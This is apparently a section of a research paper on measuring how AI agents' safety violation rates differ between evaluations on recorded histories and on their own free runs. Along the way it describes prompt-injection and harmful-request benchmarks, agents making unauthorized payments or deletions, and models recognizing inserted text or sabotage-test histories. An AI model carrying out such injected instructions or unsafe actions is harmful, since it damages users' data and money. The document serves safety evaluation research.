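In a teacher-forced test, the tester discards the agent's action without executing it, so the natural solution is to count an action that would break the rule if executed. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on blocking dangerous actions, uses the same wording for its "first hazard step". If the live agent works behind a guard that blocks some actions, the teacher-forced test needs the same guard, because using it in only one test could create a large gap by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that a guard reduced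 unsafe runs on one benchmark from 30.7% to 6.9%.

Testers can also disagree about which step contains the violation. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 runs, marks both the first visible sign of risk in each run and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. Testers who mark different turns will get different step rates but the same episode rate.

An agent's mismatch rate against safe demonstrations is different from its violation rate, because an action can differ from the demonstrated one and still be safe. An agent that exactly copies a safe action is also safe, so the violation rate can't be higher than the mismatch rate, but it can be much lower. For example, a phone agent that matches 69% of the steps in safe recordings may break a rule at anywhere from 0% to 31% of them.

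Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by defining both a safe and an unsafe action for each moment, with a third category for outputs that matched neither. Some good actions still ended up in the third category. In 98 of its 2,390 outputs, the agent asked the user what to do when the safe reference was a different action, such as tapping a particular button. Counting these as safe raised the safe-action rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Matching can also be too loose. A tap counted if it landed near enough to the target, and in 32 cases a single tap could be near enough to both the safe and unsafe targets. Tang and colleagues assigned such taps to the nearer target and checked that excluding these cases did not change the models' safety ranking.

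### From step rates to the episode rate

Let $f(h)$ be the probability that the agent's next action after history $h$ breaks a rule, with the environment in the state that $h$ describes. The teacher-forced and free-running step rates are averages of this probability over different histories:

$$r_t^{\mathrm{ref}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_{\mathrm{ref}}^t}[f(h)],\qquad r_t^{\mathrm{own}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_\pi^t}\big[f(h)\mid\text{no violation before step }t\big].$$

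The safety gap at step $t$ is $G_t=r_t^{\mathrm{own}}-r_t^{\mathrm{ref}}$.

In survival statistics, a rate like $r_t^{\mathrm{own}}$ is called a hazard, which is the chance that an event happens now if it has not happened yet. Serval measured hazards for a language model that processed a long list of records with its own answers in its history. One of the model's tasks was to recognize records it had already seen. The hazard for errors on this task rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

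That rise does not show that the model's own history made it perform worse. Records repeated after 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps, and the longest intervals were possible only late in the list. For repeats after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so these misses did not become more common. The model also began to report new records as old ones, which it had hardly ever done before, but Serval's design can't show whether time, length or the number of stored records was responsible. Subtracting a teacher-forced rate at the same step helps because, if late steps are harder regardless of who wrote the history, both rates rise and the gap stays the same.

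A run is safe only if the agent gets through every step without a violation. Multiplying the chances of getting through each step gives the chance of a safe run, and the rest is the episode violation rate:

$$P^{\mathrm{own}}=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-r_t^{\mathrm{own}}\right).$$

Each rate applies only to runs that have been safe so far, so the formula doesn't assume that steps are independent. Putting $r_t^{\mathrm{ref}}$ into the same formula gives $P^{\mathrm{ref}}$, the episode rate the agent would have if it were as likely to commit a violation at each step as it is after a reference history. The episode gap is $P^{\mathrm{own}}-P^{\mathrm{ref}}$.

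The tester should keep runs that finish early in the count and treat their remaining steps as safe, because dropping them can overstate the episode rate. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs end safely after step one, and 5 of the other 50 break a rule at step two. The episode rate is 5%. If the tester drops the finished runs, the rate at step two is 10%, and the formula gives an episode rate of 10%.

A run that the tester cuts off is different, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the standard method for such runs. It follows agents until they choose to end an episode, and treats those still going at step 20 as "censored", meaning that they count only up to that step. The paper measures when agents stop, not when they commit a violation, but the same method applies to violations.

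### A 20-step example

Suppose an agent breaks a rule 1% of the time at every step after reference histories. On its own histories, it also starts at 1%, since the history at step one is only the task, but the rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points per step:

| | Reference histories | Own histories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Step 10 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.8 points |
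| Step 20 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 3.8 points |
| Sum of the 20 step rates | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Episode rate | 18.2% | 44.6% | 26.4 points |

The gap at any single step is less than 4 points, but the episode gap is over 26 points.

The sum of the agent's own step rates exceeds the teacher-forced sum by (0.58 − 0.20) / 0.20, or 190%. This percentage corresponds to %ExAccErr, the percentage of excess error that Arora and colleagues measured for text. They summed errors over all the texts the model wrote, whereas these rates leave out a run after its first violation. The 0.58 is therefore not the average number of violations per run, and the sum can exceed 1 in a long or dangerous task.

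The episode gap also depends on the length of the run, so episode gaps are only comparable between runs of similar length. If the same trends continued for 200 steps, almost every free run would be unsafe, compared with 86.6% of runs at the teacher-forced rate. The episode gap would shrink to about 13 points even though the gap at each step kept growing.

### The next action or the rest of the run

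He et al. used one measure for the next word (EB-C) and another for a longer continuation (EB-M), and both have a counterpart for safety. The counterpart of EB-C is the step gap, $G_t$, which covers a single action after each history. For the counterpart of EB-M, the tester takes a history from either source, restores the environment to match, and lets the agent continue freely to the end of the task. The score is the share of these continuations with at least one violation.

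The gap for a single action can be very different from the gap for the rest of the run. At step 11 of the 20-step example, the agent's next action breaks a rule 3% of the time after its own histories and 1% of the time after reference histories, a gap of 2 points. If the agent continues to step 20, 32.8% of the continuations from its own histories contain a violation. The figure for reference histories depends on whether the agent starts to drift again. If its violation rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 points per step as before, 17.5% of the continuations contain a violation and the gap is 15.3 points. If the rate stays at 1%, 9.6% contain a violation and the gap is 23.2 points.

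Continuations also reveal harm that the next action only prepares for. If the agent in the disk-space task makes a bare listing at step one, testing that action alone would not reveal a violation. But the longer the agent continues, the more of its own actions both histories contain, as He and colleagues noted for text. A long continuation is therefore a good measure of how much a sound start helps, but not of how the agent would behave if every history were sound.

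### Why a difference works better than a ratio

He and colleagues divided one score by the other, and Arora and colleagues reported a percentage. For violations, the teacher-forced rate is often close to zero, and dividing by it gives unstable results. Suppose a tester scores 500 histories of each kind and finds 5 violations after the agent's own:

| Violations after reference histories | Ratio | Difference |
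|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | undefined | 1.0 point |
| 1 of 500 | 5.0 | 0.8 points |
| 2 of 500 | 2.5 | 0.6 points |

One or two chance events turn an infinite ratio into a modest one, while the difference changes by less than half a point.

Serval ran into a related problem in an experiment where irrelevant text before each message made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs. When the irrelevant text came with an exact reminder of the count, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs. Serval had planned to report the ratio of wrong answers with the reminder to wrong answers without it. That ratio was 0, and its confidence interval ran from 0 to 0 because resampling runs with no errors always gives 0. He reported the interval but said that it quantified nothing. With no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%.

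Ratios can also rank results misleadingly. When Zhang and colleagues added skills, the share of unsafe runs rose from 8.4% to 13.5% for gpt-oss-20b on the AgentHarm benchmark, and from 66.7% to 82.0% for GPT-5.4-nano on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks. The first increase is larger as a ratio (1.6 against 1.2), but the second added three times as many unsafe runs per hundred (15.3 against 5.1). Zhang and colleagues reported their changes in percentage points.

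A difference can look negligible when both rates are very low. An increase from 0.01% to 0.1% is 0.09 percentage points, but over a million steps it means about 900 more violations. Readers therefore need both rates as well as the gap.

### An upper limit on the gap

The agent's behaviour after a given history is the same in both tests. A step gap can therefore arise only if some histories are more common in one test than in the other, and the size of that difference limits the gap. Write $\tilde d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of the agent's own violation-free histories at step $t$. Then

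$$G_t=\sum_h\left(\tilde d_\pi^t(h)-d_{\mathrm{ref}}^t(h)\right)f(h).$$

Since $f(h)$ is a probability, the sum is largest if the agent always breaks a rule after histories that are more common in its own runs and never does so after the others. The sum then equals the extra probability on those more common histories. This is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the same measure that He and colleagues applied to next-word probabilities. The lowest possible value has the same size with a minus sign, so

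$$|G_t|\le \tfrac12\sum_h\left|\tilde d_\pi^t(h)-d_{\mathrm{ref}}^t(h)\right|=\mathrm{TV}\left(\tilde d_\pi^t,\,d_{\mathrm{ref}}^t\right).$$

In the disk-space task, 10% of the agent's own runs open with a bare listing and none of the recordings do. The distance is therefore 0.1, and the gap at step two can be at most 10 points. If $f$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the limit shrinks to $(b-a)$ times the distance. Here the violation rates are 1% and 40%, so the limit is 0.39 × 0.1, or 3.9 points, which equals the gap in the example.

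Real histories are much longer than "detailed listing" or "bare listing", and for long histories the limit barely constrains the gap. Suppose a task has one recording, and the agent has a 50% chance of writing each recorded step word for word. After ten steps, it has reproduced the whole history in only about 0.1% of runs. The distance is 0.999, so the limit allows a gap of up to 99.9 points, even if the agent's wording differs only in ways that don't affect safety.

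More recordings may not help the tester measure the distance. Two samples of long histories will usually have no history in common, even if both came from the same agent. In that case, the distance calculated directly from the samples would be 1, although the true distance is 0.

A practical alternative is to sort histories into a few groups by features that might matter for safety, such as whether the agent has looked inside the folders or whether the user has approved a deletion. Part of the gap then comes from groups being more or less common in the agent's own runs than in the recordings, and this part is at most the total variation distance between the two sets of group shares. The rest comes from differences within groups and has no such limit. If the agent's violation rate within each group is about the same in both tests, the difference in group shares explains most of the gap. To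 check a group that never appears in the recordings, such as the bare listings that an editor has removed, the tester has to create reference histories of that kind.

### Tasks of unequal risk

Most benchmarks mix dangerous tasks with fairly safe ones, and pooling them can create a gap that isn't there. Suppose that in 10% of tasks an agent has a 10% chance of breaking a rule at every step, whoever wrote the history. In the other 90%, it never breaks a rule. The true gap is zero in every task, but the pooled rates over 20 steps look like this:

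| | Reference histories | Own histories |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Step 20 | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| Episode rate calculated from pooled step rates | 18.2% | 8.8% |

The teacher-forced rate stays at 1% because the recordings always contain the same mix of tasks. In free running, most runs on the dangerous tasks have already had a violation by step 20, so the remaining runs come almost entirely from safe tasks. The pooled gap is −9.4 points, which makes the agent look much safer on its own histories.

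The correct episode rate is 8.8% in both tests. In the dangerous tasks, which make up a tenth of the total, $1-0.9^{20}$, or 87.8%, of runs are unsafe. The tester gets the correct rate by multiplying the step rates within each task and then averaging over tasks. Averaging first and then multiplying gives 18.2%, because the product of averages generally differs from the average of products. Here the mistake makes the gap too low, so it could hide an agent that becomes more dangerous on its own histories.

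Recordings of the same task can differ in risk. If one recorded history leads the agent into danger at every step and another at none, the tester should multiply the per-step probabilities of avoiding a violation along each recording before averaging across recordings. For free running, counting the unsafe runs directly avoids this problem, but the step rates within a task can still mislead. Runs with a risky opening tend to have an early violation, so the late steps come mostly from runs that opened well. A falling step rate is therefore not evidence that the agent became more careful.

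Researchers have had the same difficulty with task failures. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task, so their success rate falls exponentially with task length. Later analyses, including one of Ord's own, found that the failure rate seemed to decline as a task went on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, could produce the same apparent decline.

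Zhao simulated such a mixture and fitted the usual curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate falls. The fitted value was 0.532, a steep apparent decline, although the rate was constant in every simulated task. He reports that an earlier analysis of real data found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

Running each task several times helps separate the two explanations. In the pooled example, 8.8% of runs are unsafe. If every task had the same risk, two runs of the same task would both be unsafe 0.8% of the time ($0.088^2$). But both are unsafe 7.7% of the time, because the violations are concentrated in a tenth of the tasks. This calculation assumes that two runs of a task are independent given the task. Zhao warns that runs launched together may share infrastructure faults, which would also make their outcomes agree.

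He applied a more elaborate version of this idea to data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. None of his main analyses gave clear evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested that the rate does not simply fall. But this result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in the newer release it varied with how METR had obtained the human completion times. The data cover failures to complete a task, so they don't show how the rate of safety violations changes within one.

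### When the gap is negative

An agent that is too weak to reach the dangerous step looks safe in a live test. Suppose a task becomes dangerous only at step ten, when a payment page appears. A recording takes every agent to that page, but in a live run each agent has to get there by itself:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pays without permission after a recorded history | 20% | 10% |
| Reaches the payment page in its own runs | 15% | 90% |
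| Pays without permission in its own runs | 3% | 9% |
| Safety gap | −17 points | −1 point |

For simplicity, the example assumes that each agent behaves the same way on the payment page however it got there. In the live test, agent A seems three times as safe as agent B, although it is twice as likely to make the payment once it reaches that page. If a developer improves only A's ability to navigate apps, its live violation rate could rise from 3% towards 20%.

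A low teacher-forced rate of unsafe actions can also reflect inability. At the risky moments that Tang and colleagues collected, AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action only 9.5% of the time, close to the 7.9% of Claude Opus 4.6. But AutoGLM did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases, compared with 34.2% for Claude. When the agents took either the safe or the unsafe action, AutoGLM chose the safe one 66.7% of the time and Claude 88.0%.

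They also removed the screenshots from 200 of the cases, so the models could no longer see the phone's screen. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of useless ones rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Judged by the violation rate alone, the models would seem about three times as safe without the screenshots. In live tests, agents also often fail before they reach the risky state because they get lost or can't log in, as Tang and colleagues point out.

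*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) calls a similar effect the "Complexity Paradox". Agents sometimes looked safer on more complex tasks because they could not plan them, and the resulting failures looked like refusals.

A negative gap can also be a sign of real caution. In the disk-space task, an agent that stops to ask the user before deleting anything also fails to reach the dangerous step. To distinguish caution from weakness, a tester can add a harmless version of each task. An agent that stops short of the dangerous task is probably cautious if it completes the harmless one, but may only be weak if it fails at both. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, includes such "benign twins". Five proprietary configurations carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of cases, but three of them completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless twins. The open-weight and flagship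 models in the same tests completed at least 91.8% of the twins, so their much higher rates of harm reflect how they behave when they are able to act.

It also helps to split the live rate into two factors, the chance of reaching the page and the chance of paying once there. For Agent A, these are 15% and 20%, which multiply to 3%. Among runs that reach the page, its gap is zero. The second factor is undefined if an agent never reaches the page. Tang and colleagues left AutoGLM's conditional score blank for this reason on a set of 102 harder cases, where it never took either the safe or the unsafe action.

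### Recovery and irreversible harm

The rates so far stop at the first violation. But it matters whether an agent that has posted a private file takes it down a minute later or goes on to post ten more. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, define harm recovery as moving from a harmful state to a safe one in which the harm has been put right "wherever possible". A recovery rate can build on this. If $\tau$ is the step of the first violation, then

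$$R_m=\Pr\big(\text{harm undone by step }\tau+m,\text{ no further violation by then}\mid\text{first violation at }\tau,\text{ reversible}\big).$$

The tester chooses $m$, the number of steps the agent is allowed for repairing the damage. A run that ends without a repair counts as a failure to recover.

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues also built BackBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks that begin after the harm has happened, for example with personal data exposed or a malicious program running. Their approach assumes a separate detector has already found the harm, so the benchmark tests how well an agent repairs a known problem. In free running, the agent also has to notice that it has done something wrong, and its own reasoning for the harmful action is still in its history. An agent could be good at repairing harmful states it is given but rarely repair those it caused, so the recovery rate can also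 differ between supplied histories and the agent's own.

The researchers also asked people to compare pairs of recovery plans. Agreement between people who rated the same pair was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may reasonably prefer different repairs, so a recovery rate is better based on facts that can be checked, such as whether the file is offline, than on judgements of how well the agent handled it.

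The result also depends on how long a repair has to last. When Serval tested a single reminder after the first counting error, the recovery rate was 8 in 15 if five correct steps were enough and 4 in 15 if the count had to stay right to the end. Counting only relapses would be misleading because a model that never recovers can't relapse, a flaw Serval notes in his own planned criterion.

A recovery rate makes sense only for harm that can be undone. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey, describes agent actions as ranging from read-only queries to irreversible writes, deployments and payments. Whether an action is reversible also depends on the environment. Deleting a folder, for example, causes permanent loss only if there is no backup. A tester can reset a simulated disk after every run, but should classify the deletion by what it would do on a real user's computer. Some harm can be only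 partly undone. If an agent emails a confidential plan to the wrong person, asking them to delete it may limit the damage but does not make the plan secret again.

Irreversible violations need their own step and episode rates. The formulas stay the same, but a run now leaves the count only at its first irreversible violation, not at earlier, lesser ones. An agent may become more dangerous after it first breaks a rule, and these rates capture this effect, which the ordinary episode rate misses.

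Suppose an agent commits a minor violation on 2% of steps and an irreversible one on 0.1%. Over 20 steps, 2.0% of runs contain an irreversible violation. If the chance of an irreversible violation instead rises to 1% per step after the first minor one, the share of runs with an irreversible violation rises to 4.8%, while the share with any violation stays at 34.6%.

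## Running the measurement and avoiding false gaps

To find out whether fine-tuning on rewritten demonstrations made an agent safer in real use, a tester has to compare the agent before and after training, both on given histories and running on its own. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have so far used separately.

### The procedure

1. Set some tasks aside before the training starts. The editor rewrites runs on these tasks too, but the agent never trains on them.
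2. Collect four kinds of history for the held-out tasks: rewritten demonstrations, the same runs before editing, free runs by the agent under test, and free runs by another model.
3. Cut each run just before an action, and discard any history that already contains a violation.
4. Restore the environment to its state at the cut.
5. Let the agent continue to the end of the task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment.
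6. Check every action against the same rules with the same judge. The first action of each continuation gives the step score, and the whole continuation shows whether the rest of the run stays safe.
7. Repeat with the other version of the agent, using its own free runs but keeping the other three kinds of history the same.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* gives an example of the first few steps. It kept 15 of its 70 file-system tasks out of every stage of building the training data, including collecting runs and writing safe answers. For the other tasks, it saved the state between the user's last request and the agent's next action. This gave 78 states, and an audit removed two in which the harm had already happened.

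Edited histories need an extra check, because the editor may have written tool results that the environment would never return. *EvoIn* (2026), a method for fine-tuning agents on rewritten runs, re-executes the rewritten tool calls and uses the new results. A separate model then checks that the agent's later reasoning follows from results it could see. *EvoIn* is not about safety, but the same check could catch edits where the agent opens exactly the right folder because the editor knew how the original run ended.

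The agent's own runs can also be used to test the procedure. If the tester cuts them off at a given step, restores the environment and lets the agent continue, the violation rate at that step should match the rate in the original free runs. A rate of 3% in the free runs and 1% after restoring would mean that the cutting and restoring had changed the agent's behaviour. An even simpler check is to compare the teacher-forced and free-running rates at step one, where they must be the same.

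### What the results would mean

In the disk-space task, suppose the agent opened with a bare listing in 40% of its runs before training and does so in 10% afterwards. The training has not changed what it does next. It still makes a bad deletion 1% of the time after a detailed listing and 40% of the time after a bare one. All the runs that the editor rewrote had opened with a bare listing, and another model opens with one in 25% of its runs. These are the violation rates at step two:

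| Source of history | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten demonstrations | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Original runs before editing | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Another model's runs | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Agent's own runs | 16.6% | 4.9% |

The training cut the free-running rate by more than two thirds, entirely by improving the openings. None of the scores on fixed histories changed, so a tester who used only those would conclude that the training had failed. The agent is still almost five times as likely to break the rule in its own runs as after a demonstration. Of the remaining 4.9 points, 4.0 come from runs with a bare listing, so further training should show the agent what to do after one.

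Training could also have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent learns never to make a bad deletion after a detailed listing but starts with a bare listing as often as before. Its rate of bad deletions falls from 1% to 0% on demonstrations, but only from 16.6% to 16.0% when it runs freely.

The scores after the original runs help to explain such results:

| After demonstrations | In free runs | After original runs | Likely meaning |
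|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | The agent also copes with flawed histories |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | The agent avoids flawed histories but does not cope with them |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | The agent can continue a safe run but not recover from a poor start |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Its own histories have some other flaw, or the gap is false |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Either | The training did not teach the safe action |
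| Unsafe | Safe | Either | The agent is cautious in its own runs, or too weak to reach the danger |

An agent of the second kind could become dangerous if it took over another model's unfinished work. In the last case, evaluators also need to run harmless versions of the tasks to tell whether the agent is being cautious or is unable to do them.

The other model's runs help show whether the agent depends on the editor's style. If the agent is safe after rewritten runs but not after equally careful runs that nobody edited, the style of the edited text may be prompting it to behave safely, and its own runs will not contain that style.

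### Agents trained on repaired runs

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* comes closest to testing this kind of training. In its method, FATE, the agent attempts a set of development tasks, and the same model then proposes several repairs for each failed run. If a task has a working environment, software resets it, runs each repair and scores the result for security, usefulness, needless refusals and valid tool use. FATE trains only on repairs that meet minimum scores for the last three. It also excludes a repair if another scores at least as well on all four measures and better on at least one.

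After two rounds, live tests on held-out tasks showed large improvements. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads during a legitimate task, and AgentHarm asks the agent to do something harmful:

| Model | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | AgentHarm requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 88.4% → 71.8% | 7.1% → 20.3% | 84.4% → 46.9% |
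| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% → 54.0% | 13.2% → 39.2% | 71.9% → 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% → 51.2% | 15.8% → 41.7% | 67.2% → 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% → 38.4% | 22.6% → 56.6% | 62.5% → 9.4% |

On AgentDojo, the agents resisted more attacks and also completed more legitimate tasks, so they did not become safer simply by refusing everything. But more than half of the attacks on both 8-billion-parameter models still succeeded.

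These are good results for live safety, but they do not measure the safety gap, because the paper reports no scores for the agents' next actions after repaired histories. FATE also differs from ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. During training, the model receives the task, the failed run and feedback on the failure, and learns to produce the repair. A second stage uses reinforcement learning on new repairs. In the live test, the agent receives only the task, so it must use what it learned about repairing runs to avoid failures.

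The FATE-trained Qwen3-8B also became good at judging other agents' runs. It had an F1 score of 79.5% on the benchmark from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.4 scored 76.7%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe runs that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) *ATBench* states that the benchmark tests judges on completed runs and does not measure how often agents act unsafely. The privacy tests with recorded runs found that an agent can recognize a privacy leak and still commit one.

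Plaut also trained agents on recorded runs, but used preference training, in which a model sees two complete runs of a task and learns to favor the safer one. He collected the runs on ToolEmu from 27 models. He then tested the trained agents live on the 72 tasks outside the training half, and repeated the experiment with three random splits. The trained agents became much safer, and 84% of that gain survived later training for helpfulness.

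One of the four agents Plaut trained, Mistral NeMo 12B, contributed no runs to the training data, and its results were similar to the others'. An agent can therefore become safer in its own runs after training only on other models' histories. But Plaut used preference training, which also shows the agent unsafe runs and teaches it to avoid them. Fine-tuning on rewritten demonstrations shows only the safe versions, so his result may not hold there.

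### How many runs the test needs

A small test can easily miss rare violations. If an agent breaks no rule in 300 independent steps, the 95% upper confidence limit on its per-step violation rate $r$ is about 1%, found by solving $(1-r)^{300}=0.05$. At that rate, about 18% of 20-step runs would contain a violation.

Those 300 steps amount to only 15 runs of 20 steps. Fifteen clean runs also give an upper limit of 18% on the episode rate, since $(1-0.18)^{15}\approx0.05$, and this calculation does not assume that steps within a run are independent. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean runs, or 6,000 steps.

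Comparing two conditions takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between episode rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs in each condition. For 2% and 4%, this is about 1,140, and for 1% and 2% it is about 2,300. A tester who wants to know whether training changed the gap has to compare two differences, each with its own noise. Detecting a change of a given size then takes roughly twice as many runs per condition as detecting a single difference of that size.

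Using the same tasks in both conditions can reduce these numbers. Zhang and colleagues compared 316 pairs of runs with and without skills. With skills, 50 runs became unsafe and 11 became safe, a net increase of 39 unsafe runs, or 12.3 percentage points. Treating the results as two independent groups gives a standard error of 3.9 points, but treating them as pairs gives 2.4. Using different tasks in each condition would therefore require about 2.7 times as many runs for the same precision.

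Steps within a run are not independent because they share a history, and neither are runs of the same task, because they share its difficulty. If a tester runs 100 tasks ten times each, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 runs estimate the average violation rate about as precisely as $1{,}000/(1+9\times0.1)\approx526$ independent runs. Adding tasks therefore usually improves the estimate more than adding runs per task.

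The confidence interval should reflect this, and resampling by task is a simple way to make sure it does. The tester randomly draws as many tasks as the original set contains, allowing repeats, and keeps every run of each drawn task in both tests. The tester then recalculates the gap, repeats the whole process several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval. Resampling individual steps instead would usually make the interval too narrow.

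Resampling fails if there are no violations, as in Serval's experiment with reminders. The formula for clean runs still works, but it requires the number of independent observations, which may be smaller than the number of runs. If each task is either always safe or always unsafe, 300 clean runs of 30 tasks count as only 30 observations, and up to 9.5% of such tasks could still be unsafe.

### Why reweighting recorded runs rarely works

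With so many runs to pay for, a tester might hope to estimate the free-running rate from existing recordings. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to the recorded runs that the agent was more likely to produce. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the recordings and $\pi$ the agent's policy. The weight of a run $\tau$ is

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)},\qquad P^{\mathrm{own}}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[w(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau\text{ is unsafe}\}\big].$$

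The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. The environment's probabilities cancel because the environment responds the same way to either policy. The formula is exact if the recordings could include everything the agent might do.

In practice, a few recordings soon carry nearly all the weight. $n$ recordings contain roughly as much information as $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ free runs, where $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is the average squared ratio, or second moment. Suppose the recorded policy chooses each of two actions half the time at every step, while the agent prefers one of them 85% of the time. The second moment is then about 1.5 per step and grows to $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, over 20 steps. It would therefore take about 3,300 recordings to replace one free run, and about 3.8 million to replace 1,140.

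Over three steps the factor is only 3.4, so reweighting can work for very short runs or for an agent that has barely changed. But an agent's step usually contains written reasoning as well as a command, and the ratio covers every token of both. Two models will rarely assign similar probabilities to a whole paragraph.

If a person edited a rewritten demonstration, nobody knows the probability $\mu$ of the edited actions. If a model did the editing, the tester may be able to calculate $\mu$, but the finished set still contains no unsafe runs, so the indicator is zero for every recording and the estimated violation rate is zero however the agent behaves.

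### Differences in the format of the history

Even a tester who does free runs can find a false gap if the agent receives recorded histories in a different form from its own. Missing reasoning, as in the recorded phone tasks, is a common cause. To measure its effect, the tester can delete the reasoning from copies of the agent's own runs, then let the agent continue from both the originals and the copies. If the violation rates differ, missing reasoning could explain part of the gap between recorded and free runs.

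The tester may not be able to put the reasoning back exactly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied how models react to inserted text presented as their own. Some commercial models do not let users insert hidden reasoning, so the researchers placed it in the visible answer instead. They note that the two are not equivalent. With such a model, the tester may have to remove the reasoning from both kinds of history, and the result then applies only to that set-up.

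Tool calls can also differ in form. When Lauffer and colleagues switched from a student model to an expert partway through a run, they rewrote the system prompt and the earlier tool calls in the expert's usual format. A safety test needs the same conversion whenever a history comes from another model. Even valid tool calls from the editor may differ slightly in form from the agent's own.

When an agent's history gets long, a separate program decides what still fits in the context. The computer-use agents in *Beyond Task Completion* receive only their most recent turns in full, with a short summary of earlier actions and a fixed marker in place of older screenshots. If the teacher-forced test includes the complete history instead, the agent may still have a user's instruction that it would have lost in a live run.

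Testers can miss such differences. In one part of their study, Wang and colleagues found that software for reloading conversations had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, which were visible only in the raw requests to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think it had not written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed the results. The safest approach is to pass every history through the software that runs the live agent, use the same sampling settings, and compare the raw requests.

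### Models that recognize text they did not write

A perfectly formatted history may still not read like the agent's own work. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven phrasings. Then they inserted text that argued for the other answer and was presented as the model's own. They measured whether the model said, when asked, that someone else had written the text, and whether it went back to its usual answer.

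Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. With the strongest prompting, it identified 95% of insertions in its reasoning. It returned to its usual answer in 48.6% of those cases under ordinary prompting, often without identifying the text as foreign. Across all models, identifying insertions and returning to the usual answer had almost no correlation (0.08). A tester therefore cannot rule out an effect by asking the agent whether it wrote the history.

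This could bias a safety test in either direction. An agent with careless habits may return to them after a careful rewritten history, which makes the teacher-forced rate higher than it would be if the agent had done equally careful work itself. An agent given an unsafe history may reject it and behave better than it would after its own mistakes.

In safety tests, models often recognise that they did not write the history if the tester asks. When histories showed serious misbehaviour, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that it had not written them. But the researchers had no comparable runs in which Opus 4.5 itself had misbehaved, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own history. In a separate test with 2,772 items based on ordinary conversations, models asked only to continue the conversation almost never mentioned an inserted message, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6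 ever did. This may explain why the Claude models in UK AISI's sabotage tests showed little sign of noticing that they had not written the earlier steps.

The models also used cues that have little to do with authorship. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software-repair run as their own if it had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all runs, including most of its own successful ones. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often after a different model had rephrased it, but the rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual answer. An editor model that rewrites a run also rephrases it, so rewritten demonstrations may be especially easy to recognize.

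A model can behave differently on text it wrote itself, even when nobody asks it who the author is. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Across model families, entropy was three to four times lower when models processed their own text. They also compared models' own answers with other chat models' answers to the same 20 prompts. The difference in entropy was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

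An agent may therefore choose its actions more randomly after someone else's history. If its most likely action is safe, the extra randomness will tend to raise the teacher-forced violation rate and make the gap look smaller. The agent is also more predictable on its own text in real use, so this part of the gap exists there too, but the agent's mistakes don't cause it. In the one model whose training stages G. and Lindsey compared, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on demonstrations might therefore change the gap through this effect alone.

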